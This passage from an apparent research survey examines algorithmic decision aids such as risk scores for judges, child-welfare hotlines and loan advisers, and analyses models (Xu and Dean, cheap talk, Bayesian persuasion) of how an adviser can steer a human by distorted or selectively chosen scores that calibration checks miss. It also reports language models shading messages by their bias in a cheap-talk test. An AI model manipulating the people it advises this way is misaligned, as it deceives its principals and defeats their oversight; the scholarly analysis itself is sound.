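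Judges also kept a lot of discretion. Fewer than half of the defendants recommended for an alternative sentence received one, and judges seemed to use the tool less over time. They were particularly reluctant to follow it for young defendants, who tend to score high because young people reoffend more. The tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. In a simulation where judges always followed the tool, the increase was 15 percentage points.

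If the state had counted these departures as errors, it would have misunderstood them. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less culpable, and the score measured only risk. In these cases the judges were pursuing an aim that the tool left out. (Most sentences in Virginia follow a guilty plea, so some of this discretion belonged to prosecutors.)

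### When the recommendation is wrong

To learn whether people follow bad advice, researchers can plant errors in test cases. They cannot ethically do this with real reports of child abuse, but a software fault once introduced errors into such cases. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide which calls to investigate. From August 2016, the workers saw a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home was high enough, the system labelled the investigation "mandatory", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the case.

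The fault fed wrong inputs into the score for some families. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the scores the workers had seen, using data up to the end of 2017.

The workers did take the tool into account. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58 per cent of the cases that would have met the mandatory threshold. Afterwards, they investigated 71 per cent of such cases. They investigated about 45 per cent of all cases in both periods, so the tool seems to have changed which families they investigated rather than how many.

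Workers were also less likely to follow a mandatory label when it was wrong, investigating 57 per cent of those cases compared with 66 per cent of all cases with the label. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score should have been higher and around 30 per cent of the rest. More than half of the investigated cases with underestimated scores led to services for the family, compared with 15 per cent of the other investigated cases in that range, so the workers seem to have noticed real differences between the cases.

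Many of the families in the 57 per cent may have looked worrying without any label. Nobody knows how many of them workers would have investigated unaided, so the figure does not show how often workers blindly obeyed. A score counts as "wrong" here if it differed from what the model should have produced, but a correctly calculated score can also be wrong about a child. The errors were not randomly distributed, and most were small.

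Workers investigated the highest-risk cases about equally often however low the displayed score was, so it is unclear why the share of these cases they investigated jumped in the month the tool arrived. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the jump to the tool because they know of no other change at the time, but they had no comparison group like the ineligible defendants in Virginia.

The workers also had unusually good conditions for catching mistakes. They heard the call, could look up the records that the faulty score had misread, and had learned to decide without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff who start after the tool arrives would do as well. A loan manager who sees only the score could not notice the same kind of fault.

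### Why the effect changes with use

People may respond to a decision aid differently after a year than on the first day. They may come to follow it without thinking, tire of its warnings and ignore them, or learn when it is reliable. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes.

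They define four effects on outcomes, such as whether a diagnosis was correct, but the same comparisons work for agreement with recommendations. Suppose a manager makes the recommended decision in 60 of 100 cases if he has never had the adviser, in 70 when he first gets it, and in 90 after using it on every file for months. The *immediate effect* is 10 cases in 100, and the *habituation effect*, from repeated use, is 20. They add up to the *global effect* of 30, which is the change the bank would get by giving him the adviser permanently. The *skilling effect* compares a manager who has just lost the adviser with one who never had it. If the manager who lost it makes worse decisions, using the adviser has eroded his skill.

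A trial that randomises file by file can misestimate the global effect, which is the effect of showing recommendations for every file rather than none. In a simplified version of one of Wang and Baiocchi's models, a manager sees the recommendation for half of his files and becomes only half as used to it as he would if he saw it for all of them. He therefore makes the recommended decision in 80 of 100 cases when he sees the recommendation and in 60 of 100 when he doesn't. The estimated effect would be 20 cases per 100, when the bank should expect 30. If he were growing tired of the recommendations instead, the trial would overstate the effect.

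This could apply to the trials in Dane County and Utah, since the same judges decided cases with and without the PSA. In Dane County, Imai and colleagues tested whether earlier cases affected later ones and found no sign of it, but Wang and Baiocchi note that the test may have been too weak to detect an effect.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" trial, which randomises people instead of files. Some managers always have the adviser and some never do. Others start without it and get it at different times, and the rest start with it and lose it at different times. At any moment, the bank can then compare a new user with an experienced one, and someone who has just lost the adviser with someone who never had it. With five periods, this requires ten schedules and so at least ten managers. The estimates are also less precise than in a trial that randomises by file. A bank that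 only wants the global effect can assign managers to have the adviser always or never, which uses its data more efficiently. Wang and Baiocchi assume that the algorithm stays the same throughout and that managers do not influence each other, so an update halfway through the trial or conversations between managers could spoil the comparison.

### A procedure for the bank

1. Calculate the recommendation for every file, including those where the manager will not see it, and record it before he decides. Keep a record of any inputs he enters or changes, because he may influence the recommendation through them.

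2. Withhold the recommendation from randomly chosen managers for a few months and compare how often the two groups make the recommended decision. If there are too few managers, randomise by file and bear in mind that the result may miss the effect of habit. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting office A's 2-point difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about 2,200 files. About 40 would be enough for office B's 30 points. Both numbers should be higher in practice, because one manager's decisions tend to resemble each other.

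3. Compare the groups separately for files that the adviser would approve and files that it would refuse. Otherwise, shifts in opposite directions may cancel out, as they did in Dane County.

4. Measure the effect of changing a recommendation on closed files, where no applicant can suffer. Give some managers a file with a high score, others the same file with a low score, and a third group the file with no score. Include some scores that are clearly wrong given the rest of the file. The group without a score shows which mistakes managers would have made anyway. Managers may be more careful when they know it is a test, so mix these files into ordinary training work if possible.

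5. Repeat the measurements after several months and after every significant update to the adviser, as part of the bank's standing audits. Include some managers who have recently stopped using it, to see whether they can still do the work without it.

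## Steering a decision-maker who follows a fixed rule

A bank that has measured how its loan manager responds to different scores could steer him by picking the score it predicts will lead to the decision it wants. Xu and Dean spend the first half of their paper on when this works and how an adviser could learn enough to do it. The manager in this part of the model follows a fixed rule, so he never changes how he responds to scores, and he doesn't know that anyone chooses them for their effect on him.

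### The log-odds rule

The model puts recommendations and decisions on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is better for the applicant.

- *x* is everything in the file that the adviser uses, and *x*′ is the part that affects the manager's decision.
- *m* is the ideal decision, which the adviser works out from *x*. It is ideal by the designer's standards. In the loan example, it is the applicant's true chance of repaying.
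- *n* is the recommendation.
- *y* is the manager's decision. If *y* is 0.80, he offers the terms he thinks right for someone with an 80 per cent chance of repaying.
- *g* is his decision rule, which turns the recommendation and the features he attends to into a decision: *y* = *g*(*n*, *x*′).

The designer wants *y* to be as close as possible to *m* but can only choose *n*. An honest adviser would report *n* = *m*. That would be enough if the manager took reports at face value, but people tend to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. Xu and Dean describe this with a formula that Gonzalez and Wu proposed in 1999:

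*y* = *δn*ᵞ / (*δn*ᵞ + (1 − *n*)ᵞ)

The formula is easier to follow in odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A chance of 0.80 gives odds of 0.80 / 0.20 = 4. The manager in effect raises the reported odds to the power *γ*, multiplies them by *δ*, and acts on the result. The rule is called "linear in log odds" because the logarithm of the odds he acts on is a linear function of the logarithm of the reported odds.

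The exponent *γ* is the *curvature*, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how sharply he distinguishes one probability from another. A child who understands only "no", "maybe" and "yes" has a curvature near 0, while experts betting in their own field come fairly close to 1. The multiplier *δ* is the *elevation*, which raises or lowers his decisions regardless of the report. It depends on the features he attends to, so a manager who favours homeowners has a higher elevation for them.

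Xu and Dean's loan manager has a curvature of 0.5 and an elevation of 1, so he acts on the square root of the odds in the report. Suppose an applicant has a 0.80 chance of repaying, which is odds of 4. If the adviser reports 0.80, the manager acts on odds of 2, a chance of about 0.67, and his terms are too cautious. The adviser has to report odds of 16, a chance of about 0.94, to make him act on odds of 4.

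The manager departs from the report in both cases. With the false report, he makes exactly the decision the designer wanted, so a manager can disagree with every score he sees and still have no control over the outcome.

This soon requires the adviser to report extreme probabilities. If an applicant has a 0.95 chance of repaying, the adviser would have to report 0.997 for the manager to arrive at 0.95. If the software shows only whole percentages and never more than 99, the adviser cannot raise this manager's estimate above 0.91.

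Xu and Dean's second example is a judge who decides on pretrial release. The judge considers only the defendant's gender and is more lenient towards women. Suppose the ideal decision is 0.4 for both a woman and a man. To get this decision, the adviser has to report 0.27 for the woman and 0.64 for the man. A curvature of 0.5, with an elevation of about 1.1 for women and 0.5 for men, would produce these figures. Under that rule, honest reports of 0.4 would lead to decisions of 0.47 for the woman and 0.29 for the man.

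Anyone who saw only the two reports would conclude that the algorithm was biased against women. Xu and Dean leave open whether the judge is more lenient to women because he is prejudiced or because he knows they are more likely to appear in court. In the model, even the second reason doesn't justify his leniency. The ideal decision already reflects everything in the file, including gender, so he would be counting gender twice.

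### When full control is possible

The adviser has *full control* over a case if some recommendation would lead the decision-maker, given what he sees of the case, to make exactly the ideal decision. In symbols, *g*(*n*, *x*′) = *m* for some *n* between 0 and 1.

A decision-maker can meet the condition for full control even if he is inflexible. Xu and Dean give the example of a judge who considers only harsh sentences for murder. If the designer also wants a harsh sentence in every murder case, the adviser has full control over this judge, because his limits never rule out a sentence the designer wants.

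The adviser loses control when the manager's limits rule out the ideal decision. Suppose the loan manager never gives an applicant with a past bankruptcy a decision above 0.6, however high the adviser's score. One such applicant went bankrupt over a medical bill and has paid every debt since, and her true chance of repaying is 0.8. Even if the adviser reports a score of 1, the manager's decision is only 0.6. The adviser may still have full control over the same manager for another applicant with a past bankruptcy, whose ideal decision is 0.5.

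The log-odds rule has no such limits. If the curvature is above 0, the decision rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the report does, so exactly one report produces the ideal decision. At a curvature of 0, the report makes no difference. Choosing this formula with a curvature above 0 therefore guarantees that the manager can be steered to the ideal decision. Xu and Dean use the formula for illustration, and their general condition holds for any rule. But a manager who would treat repayment as certain because his screen showed a score of 1 is unusually easy to steer. Real managers often have limits that no score can shift, such as a maximum loan for a given income. In this part of the model, such limits are the manager's only protection against steering by someone who knows his rule, but they also make him ignore good news about the woman with the medical bill.

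### Learning the rule from honest advice

A designer rarely knows the manager's rule in advance, so Xu and Dean ask whether the designer could learn it from records of the features, recommendation and decision in past cases. They assume that the designer knows the rule's general form and which features the manager considers, but not the curvature or the weight of each feature in setting the elevation. If the records meet two conditions, they determine the curvature and weights uniquely.

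The *rank condition*, familiar from linear regression, requires that the features the manager attends to vary separately enough to tell their effects apart. If every self-employed applicant in the records rents and every employee owns a home, no amount of data will show which of these facts the manager cares about. Under the log-odds rule, at least one report must also differ from 0.5, because a report of 0.5 means odds of 1, which stay at 1 whatever the curvature.

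The *independence condition*, as Xu and Dean summarise it in their slides, requires the recommendation and the features the manager sees to vary independently. Suppose the adviser reported 0.8 for every homeowner and 0.4 for every renter. If the manager gave homeowners better terms, no one could tell from the records whether he was responding to the score or to home ownership.

Under the log-odds rule, two cases that look alike to the manager but drew different recommendations are enough to meet the independence condition. Suppose the adviser reported 0.50 for one applicant and the manager acted on 0.50. For another applicant with the same job, income and housing, it reported 0.80 and he acted on 0.67. The reported odds rose from 1 to 4, and the odds he acted on rose from 1 to 2. Nothing else he attends to had changed, so the report must have caused the increase. Since 4 to the power *γ*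 is 2, the curvature is 0.5, and since odds of 1 led to odds of 1, the elevation for applicants like these is 1. The designer can then predict that reporting 0.94 will lead him to act on 0.80. Steering him on other kinds of applicant also requires the rank condition to hold.

Xu and Dean show that such pairs may arise from honest reports, because the adviser uses more of the file than the manager does. Two applicants who look the same to the manager can therefore have different honest scores. For example, if a lending officer notices only an applicant's gender, the records need only contain two women with different credit scores and his decisions about them. A designer could also create such pairs by adding random noise to the reports, but this would make some reports less accurate.

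This may be the most worrying result in the first half of the paper. A bank could run an honest adviser for a year and end up with everything it needs to run a dishonest one. Checking that year's scores against repayments would reveal nothing wrong, because the check can detect distorted reports only once they have begun.

Other settings make learning harder. *Learning and Dynamic Route Recommendation Under Unknown Traveler Compliance and Road Conditions* (2026) considers travellers who either follow a recommended route or take their default one. Only recommendations that differ from the default reveal anything about compliance, because otherwise travellers take the same route whether or not they comply. *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (2026) looks at a platform that observes only whether people follow its suggestions or deviate. It can learn their preferences if their choices are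 somewhat random, but not if they always choose what is best for them, because only in the first case does the frequency of deviation indicate how much they dislike a suggestion.

### Mistaken estimates and yes-or-no decisions

Xu and Dean describe their results as a "fundamental limit", meaning what an adviser could achieve in the best case. They assume, for instance, that the adviser's estimate of the ideal decision is exact. Suppose instead that it estimates an applicant's chance of repaying at 0.80 when the true figure is 0.60. If it reports 0.80, the manager acts on 0.67 and is only slightly too generous. If it reports 0.94 to offset his caution, he acts on 0.80, and his decision reflects the adviser's full error. His habit of discounting high scores distorts decisions when the scores are exact but reduces error when they are overconfident. A designer therefore needs good evidence that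 the adviser's estimates are right before offsetting it.

Decisions in the model are also continuous, like an interest rate, but many real ones are yes or no. Xu and Dean reply that a score and a cut-off often lie behind a yes-or-no decision. Such decisions are easier to steer in one respect, because the adviser does not need a precise correction. Suppose the manager approves a loan when the chance he acts on is at least 0.75, which is also the bank's cut-off. Because of his curvature, he approves only when the report is 0.90 or higher, so accurate reports lead him to turn away everyone with a true chance between 0.75 and 0.90. The adviser can get these applicants approved with any report of 0.90 or higher.

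Learning the manager's rule from his approvals and refusals is harder, because each decision shows only which side of his cut-off the applicant fell on. The designer could not recover the curvature this way, but would need only the point at which this manager starts to approve applicants of a given kind. Records of honest scores on both sides of 0.90 would be enough to locate it.

### People who do not always respond the same way

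Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tried something close to Xu and Dean's correction on real people. Participants answered questions such as which period a painting came from or whether a comment was sarcastic. They marked their answer and confidence on a slider, saw advice, and could then move the slider. The advice was the average answer of an earlier group, standing in for an AI model. Participants changed their response in 35 to 56 per cent of cases, depending on the task.

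Vodrahalli and colleagues used these data to train a model that predicts whether a person will respond to advice, and by how much. They used the model to choose a formula, also in log odds, for exaggerating the confidence of the advice. They then recruited 50 new people for each of four tasks and randomly showed them either the original or the exaggerated advice. The exaggerated advice improved final accuracy on nearly all the tasks. British participants did two of the tasks with the formula learned from Americans, and it raised their accuracy by 5.2 percentage points.

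This is decent evidence that a learned model of human behaviour can make distorted advice more effective than honest advice. But on the paintings the advice was right 90 per cent of the time, while people alone were right 64 per cent of the time, so anything that made them follow it more was likely to help. Vodrahalli and colleagues did not test experts, and they acknowledge that their AI can mislead users and that the method is not yet suitable for practical use. They were also far from full control, since many participants still didn't move the slider.

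An adviser can be designed around how people respond to it without reporting falsely. *Designing Behavior-Aware AI to Improve the Human-AI Team Performance* proposes weighting the adviser's training cases by how confident people are, because people accept advice more readily when they are unsure of their own judgement. This changes what the adviser is good at, but not how it reports what it finds.

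If a person's responses are partly random, a designer can choose only the odds of different decisions. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (Ma, Bastianello and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this case, which picks the recommendation with the lowest expected loss across the person's possible responses. Suppose the bank wants the manager to charge 8 per cent interest. When the adviser recommends 8, he charges 8 in 60 cases out of 100 and 10 in the other 40. When it recommends 7, he charges 8 in 80 cases and 7 in the other 20. If the bank's loss is the distance from 8, the average loss is 0.8 points when the adviser recommends 8 and 0.2 when it recommends 7. Recommending 7 is therefore better, but no wording or number in the set of possible recommendations would remove the loss entirely.

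The method uses past records to learn how people respond, with noise added to protect each record. In simulations of a driver following another car, its recommendations did better than ones that ignored how drivers respond, although the driver data were synthetic.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet make a similar point about linked decisions in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022). If a drug is the best treatment only with regular blood tests, recommending it may be bad advice for a doctor who will probably skip the tests. But if the doctor will follow either the whole plan or none of it, the best plan is also the best advice, however likely she is to ignore it.

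A manager may also consult a chatbot. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri study an adviser whose client takes a weighted average of his own view, the adviser's recommendation and, some of the time, a chatbot's opinion. Suppose the bank is the adviser, it and the manager both think 8 per cent is the right rate, and the chatbot will suggest 10. Without the chatbot, the manager gives his own view and the bank's recommendation equal weight. If he consults the chatbot, he gives its opinion half the weight and splits the rest equally between the other two. The bank should then recommend 8 if he won't consult the chatbot and 4 if he will, and the manager will charge 8 in both cases.

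But the adviser has to report before anyone knows whether the manager will ask for a second opinion. If the chance that he will is one half, the adviser's best recommendation is 7.2, and the manager ends up charging either 7.6 or 8.8. Steering therefore remains complete as long as the second opinion is predictable and the manager either always or never asks for it. If he asks only some of the time, the designer is left with a loss, which is larger if the designer cannot predict the second opinion.

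Liu and Sinchaisri also ran a forecasting experiment with 69 participants. When the second source was wrong, one policy set the main adviser's number equally far off in the opposite direction, so that the errors would cancel if people averaged the two numbers. The average error of people's final forecasts was 24.9 with this policy and 30.3 with unadjusted advice, but the estimate of the difference is too imprecise to rule out no effect. In earlier rounds with both sources, participants had given about a third of the weight to their own first guess, which the policy did not take into account.

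All these methods still need the pattern of responses to stay the same. Ma and colleagues assume that it does not change while the records are collected, and Vodrahalli and colleagues treat each person as static. If the loan manager gradually comes to trust the scores and his curvature rises from 0.5 to 1, a report of 0.94 makes him act on 0.94. The old correction then makes him far too generous, and the designer won't know unless she keeps measuring his responses.

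### What is lost when the manager knows more

The most important assumption about the loan manager is that he knows nothing the adviser doesn't. Suppose the adviser estimates an applicant's chance of repaying at 0.80, but the manager knows that the factory where she works is about to close. The closure cuts her true odds of repaying from 4:1 to 1:1, so her chance is 0.50. The manager correctly divides the odds he acts on by four, but he still has his curvature of 0.5.

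The other applicants from the factory live in the same postcode, which is in the file. In the bank's records, the manager seems strangely harsh to people from that postcode, and the bank may take this for prejudice. The applicant's outcome depends on how much of the manager's behaviour the adviser tries to correct.

| What the adviser corrects | Report | Decision (true chance 0.50) |
|---|---|---|
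| Nothing | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| His curvature | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| His curvature and his supposed prejudice | 0.996 | 0.80 |

Correcting only the curvature gives the right answer because it preserves his knowledge of the factory. Correcting everything the adviser cannot explain cancels out that knowledge and makes the decision less accurate than it would be with an honest score. Repayment data could help the bank distinguish his knowledge from prejudice, but only for applicants who got a loan.

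Xu and Dean suggest that the adviser could instead ask the human for his private information and include it in its estimate. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes asking the person how far the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information it doesn't use, rather than asking for his own forecast. In the paper's models, this makes predictions more accurate because people make random errors. The manager would say that the score should drop by 30 points because of the factory, though he might well exaggerate if he suspected that the bank was steering him.

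People often use their private information badly, which might seem to strengthen the case for steering. In an online experiment in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, participants predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. They tended to give the algorithm's prediction the same weight whether or not they had valuable information it lacked, and this raised their errors by 20 to 61 per cent. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes the abstract of a study by Agarwal and colleagues, in which radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and failed to allow for the overlap between the two.

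Exaggerating the algorithm's scores would not stop people from giving it the same weight in every case. It would push them towards the algorithm both when they have nothing to add, which helps, and when they know about the factory, which hurts. Being open with people worked better in the product experiments. Showing them which features the algorithm used reduced their errors by 25 per cent, and an intervention that got them to adjust its prediction only for their private information reduced errors by 34 per cent.

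Private information is also less of a problem for an adviser that shows true facts. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) studies an algorithm that chooses which features of a case to point out to a person. If he draws the right conclusions from what he sees, the features that are best to highlight for someone without private information also give the best guarantee when the designer doesn't know what else he knows. The manager with a curvature of 0.5 does not draw the right conclusions, so this guarantee would not cover him until he learned to read the scores correctly.

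## Steering a decision-maker who sees it coming

The bank in the last section could steer its loan manager because he never asked how it chose the scores it showed him. Suppose he starts to wonder why a fifth of the applicants with scores of 94 default. Once he knows that the bank picks scores for their effect on him, he can change how he reads them, and the bank has to expect this. Xu and Dean study this situation in the second half of their paper. Economists had already studied it for decades with human advisers.

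### A race between the bank and the manager

In this part of the model, the manager reads probabilities correctly but wants different decisions from the bank. Xu and Dean give the example of a loan officer who believes women should get more loans. Suppose the bank wants a woman's terms to match her true chance of repaying, which Xu and Dean call the *state*, while the manager wants to give her the terms that someone with twice her odds of repaying would get. The bank and the manager take turns changing their rules. Each knows the other's current rule but doesn't consider the other's next move.

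For a woman with a true chance of 0.50, which is odds of 1, the first five rounds look like this:

| Round | What happens | Report | Manager multiplies the odds by | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The adviser reports honestly | 0.50 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 2 | The bank lowers the reports | 0.33 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | The manager allows for this | 0.33 | 4 | 0.67 |
| 4 | The bank lowers them further | 0.20 | 4 | 0.50 |
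| 5 | The manager allows for this too | 0.20 | 8 | 0.67 |

In round 3, the manager doubles the odds twice, first to undo the bank's distortion and then to get the woman better terms. The bank has full control in rounds 2 and 4, but only until the manager notices what it is doing. The woman's terms depend on which side moved last, even though that is unrelated to her.

The reports gradually lose their meaning. By its tenth change, the bank divides the true odds by 1,024, so it reports about 0.001 for this woman. The manager could still decode the report in theory, because every true chance has its own report. But if his screen shows whole percentages, everyone whose true chance is below about 84 per cent appears as 0. At the limit that Xu and Dean describe, the adviser reports 0 for everyone who is not certain to repay, and the manager gives the best possible terms to anyone with a higher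 report. At that point the reports no longer let the bank control his decisions or give him the information he needed.

A more far-sighted bank would see that lowering the scores helps it for only one round. It might prefer reports that the manager has no reason to reinterpret.

### Why only rough advice survives

Xu and Dean next let both sides choose their rules at the same time. They look for an *equilibrium*, a pair of rules that neither side wants to change if the other keeps its own. Exact scores cannot be part of an equilibrium where the two sides disagree. If every true chance had its own report, the manager could infer the true chance and make the decision he prefers, and the bank would then want to change the reports.

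This is a version of *cheap talk*, advice from an interested party who has not committed in advance to any way of reporting. Sending a message carries no penalty in itself, and the recipient cannot check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that in any equilibrium of such a game, the adviser divides the range of possible facts into intervals and in effect reveals only which interval the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021) later found mistakes in the proof but confirmed the theorem.

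The standard example has states spread evenly between 0 and 1. Suppose the manager now wants his decision to equal the applicant's true chance, and the bank wants it to be 0.05 higher. This gap is the *bias*. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual decision and the one it wants. (The bank is now the more generous side, but reversing the disagreement would only reverse the order of the intervals.)

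If the manager believed exact scores, the bank would add 0.05 to each, he would learn to subtract it, and the bank would then inflate the scores further. If the adviser instead reports only "low", "middle" or "high", with cut points at 0.133 and 0.467, the manager's best response is to choose the midpoint of the reported interval, which is 0.067, 0.30 or 0.733.

For an applicant whose true chance is 0.40, the bank would like a decision of 0.45. If the adviser truthfully reports "middle", the manager decides 0.30, which is 0.15 too low for the bank. If it reports "high", he decides 0.733, which is 0.28 too high. The bank would like to exaggerate a little, but the only exaggeration available leads to a decision further from its target than the truth does, so it prefers the truth.

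The cut points have to be exactly where the bank is indifferent between the two reports. For an applicant at 0.467 it wants a decision of 0.517, and both 0.30 and 0.733 are about 0.217 away from that. This condition makes each interval longer than the one below it by four times the bias, here 0.2. Intervals of 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533 fill the range. A fourth is impossible, because the second, third and fourth would have to exceed the first by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and these differences alone add up to more than 1. In general, *N* intervals are possible with a bias of *b* only if

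2*bN*(*N* − 1) < 1.

A larger bias therefore never allows more intervals and often forces the adviser to use fewer. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) calculate that the adviser can use at most seven intervals with a bias of 0.01, four with 0.04, three with 0.08 and two with 0.12. With a bias of 0.25 or more, only one interval is left and the adviser conveys nothing, which economists call *babbling*. Xu and Dean reverse the relationship in one sentence, writing that the number of intervals never falls as the bias grows. This is a slip, because they write in the next sentence, as Crawford and Sobel originally showed, that closer aims allow more informative advice.

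Three rough labels still reduce the manager's average loss from 0.083 without any advice to 0.016. But he gives the same terms to an applicant with a chance of 0.48 and one with a chance of 0.99. The bank's average loss is 0.018, about seven times the 0.0025 it would be if the manager received honest exact scores and believed them. The bank loses more because the manager knows it is free to shade the scores.

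Three intervals is also the best case. Babbling, where the scores convey nothing and the manager ignores them, is always an equilibrium, however small the bias. The bank has no reason to make the scores informative if the manager ignores them, and he is right to ignore them if they are uninformative. Crawford and Sobel show, under some further assumptions, that both sides would prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals if they had to choose before the adviser learned the facts. This gives them a reason to settle on that equilibrium but doesn't guarantee that they will.

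In Xu and Dean's version, the bias depends on the features the manager sees, so each group of applicants has its own equilibrium. If the manager who wants to help women shares the bank's aims for men, the adviser can give him exact scores for men but only intervals for women, so he would decide the women's cases on worse information. The problem is greatest in the middle of the range, because doubling the odds raises the decision by 0.17 for a woman with a chance of 0.50 but by only 0.01 for one with a chance of 0.98. Xu and Dean apply the theorem only to cases away from 0 and 1, because the manager and the adviser agree completely at those two points.

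### What language models do in the same game

Hasani Balyani and colleagues adapted the cheap-talk game to test large language models. They gave a model the true state, the bias and its payoff rule, and asked it to write one message to a person who would then choose a number. They collected almost 40,000 messages from eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

The models reported the true number when there was no bias and mostly reported the true number plus the bias when there was one, rather than giving intervals. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5 per cent of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. The results hardly changed whether the instructions stressed honesty or told the model to maximise its payoff. The more capable models could produce intervals when asked. After a hint about how many intervals the theory allows, the reasoning models stated a correct one in 20 to 99 per cent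 of their messages.

The bank's first move is to add a fixed amount to every number. A manager who knows the bias can subtract it and recover the truth, while one who takes the number at face value makes the decision that the adviser's payoff rewards. So the theory seems too pessimistic about how much information gets through, at least for these models, though the manager is protected only if they know how large the bias is. People in laboratory versions of the game also tend to reveal more than the theory predicts.

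The models in this test could not learn from the other side's reaction, and an adviser that keeps training on the decisions it produces might behave differently. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026) analyses communication that develops through reinforcement learning, in which a system repeats actions that were rewarded. It finds that no equilibrium can be learnt when the two sides' preferences are misaligned. This suggests that, much as in the race, continual retraining could prevent the adviser's messages from having a stable meaning for a manager to learn.

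### Steering with true information

In the cheap-talk example, the bank would gain if it could bind itself to honest scores. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies a designer that can bind itself and does so purely for its own benefit. The designer commits in advance to which information it will reveal. The decision-maker knows about this commitment and draws correct inferences from whatever she learns. Kamenica (2019) distinguishes persuasion in this sense from changing people's incentives and from making an action easier for them.

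In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor wants every defendant convicted, guilty or not. The judge knows that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty. She considers convicting an innocent person as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts if the chance of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but he must by law report the full result.

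Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If an investigation uncovered the whole truth, she would convict the 30 guilty defendants. The prosecutor can get 60 convictions by choosing an investigation that returns "guilty" for all 30 of them and for 30 of the 70 innocent defendants. The judge knows exactly why he chose it, but she still convicts on a "guilty" result because the chance of guilt is then 30 in 60, which is just enough for her to convict. She acquits the remaining 40 defendants, who get the result "innocent".

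The judge gets nothing out of it. Without the prosecutor she acquits 100 people and is right about 70 of them. With him, she is right about the 30 guilty people she convicts and the 40 innocent people she acquits, which is again 70. He has given her nothing but truthful reports and changed 60 of her decisions, and 30 innocent people have been punished. (If he included only 29 innocent people among the "guilty" results, she would be right 71 times, so he can leave her a tiny gain if he wants her to be sure of convicting.)

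Checking the results would not expose him either. Half the people with the result "guilty" are guilty, and none of those with the result "innocent" are, just as the judge believes. Her beliefs are *calibrated*, meaning that events she gives a probability *p* happen in a share *p* of cases. Comparing scores with outcomes would catch a bank that reports 0.94 when the true figure is 0.80, but not a designer who steers by choosing what to find out.

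The same method works on loans. Suppose a broker supplies the adviser and earns a commission on every approved loan. Of 900 applicants, 180 will default. The manager again minds a default nine times as much as a lost customer, so his cut-off is a risk of 10 per cent. Without advice the risk is 20 per cent, so he refuses everyone. The broker designs the adviser to flag 100 of the 180 future defaulters and nobody else. Of the other 800 applicants, 80 will default, which is exactly 10 per cent, so the manager approves them all. By his own standards he has gained nothing, because 80 defaults, each counted nine times, are as bad as losing the 720 good customers he would have refused without advice.

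The manager might well be impressed with the adviser, since every applicant it flags really would have defaulted. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this is a general feature of the scheme that is best for the designer. A decision-maker who takes the action the designer likes least can be certain that it is right, while one who does what the designer wants is typically only just convinced. Checking the flagged files would therefore mislead the manager about how informative the adviser is about the rest.

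This kind of steering has a limit. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other way of communicating with a decision-maker who reasons correctly could gain the designer more, whether or not the designer can commit. In the prosecutor's case, the largest possible share of convictions is the prior chance of guilt divided by the judge's threshold, 0.3 / 0.5, or 60%. If the judge required a 0.9 chance of guilt, the prosecutor could convict only 33 defendants in 100, about 3 of them innocent. So a high standard of proof protects defendants even when the prosecutor controls all the evidence.

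### Finding the best scheme

Kamenica and Gentzkow's general method starts with a graph of the designer's payoff against the decision-maker's belief. For the prosecutor, the payoff is 0 when the judge's belief in guilt is below 0.5 and 1 when it is 0.5 or above. An investigation replaces the judge's prior belief of 0.3 with one of several new beliefs, which need only average 0.3 when weighted by how often each occurs. Little (2023) explains in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion* that if the judge expected to be more convinced, on average, after the investigation, she should already be more convinced now.

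The prosecutor's scheme leaves her with a belief of 0 in 40 per cent of cases and 0.5 in 60 per cent, which averages 0.3. His average payoff is the height, at 0.3, of the straight line joining the points on the graph for those two beliefs. The line rises from 0 at a belief of 0 to 1 at a belief of 0.5, so his average payoff is 0.6. No other line between points on the graph is higher at 0.3.

Repeating this for every possible prior traces out the *concave envelope*, the lowest curve that lies on or above the graph and never bends upwards. Here it climbs in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the prior goes from 0 to 0.5, and then stays level. In symbols, let *v*(*μ*) be the designer's payoff when the decision-maker holds belief *μ*, *τ*(*μ*) the share of cases in which she holds it, and *μ*₀ her prior. The designer chooses *τ* to maximise

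Σ *τ*(*μ*)*v*(*μ*), subject to Σ *τ*(*μ*)*μ* = *μ*₀.

The highest expected payoff the designer can achieve is the height of the envelope at the prior, so persuasion helps the designer only if the envelope is above the graph there.

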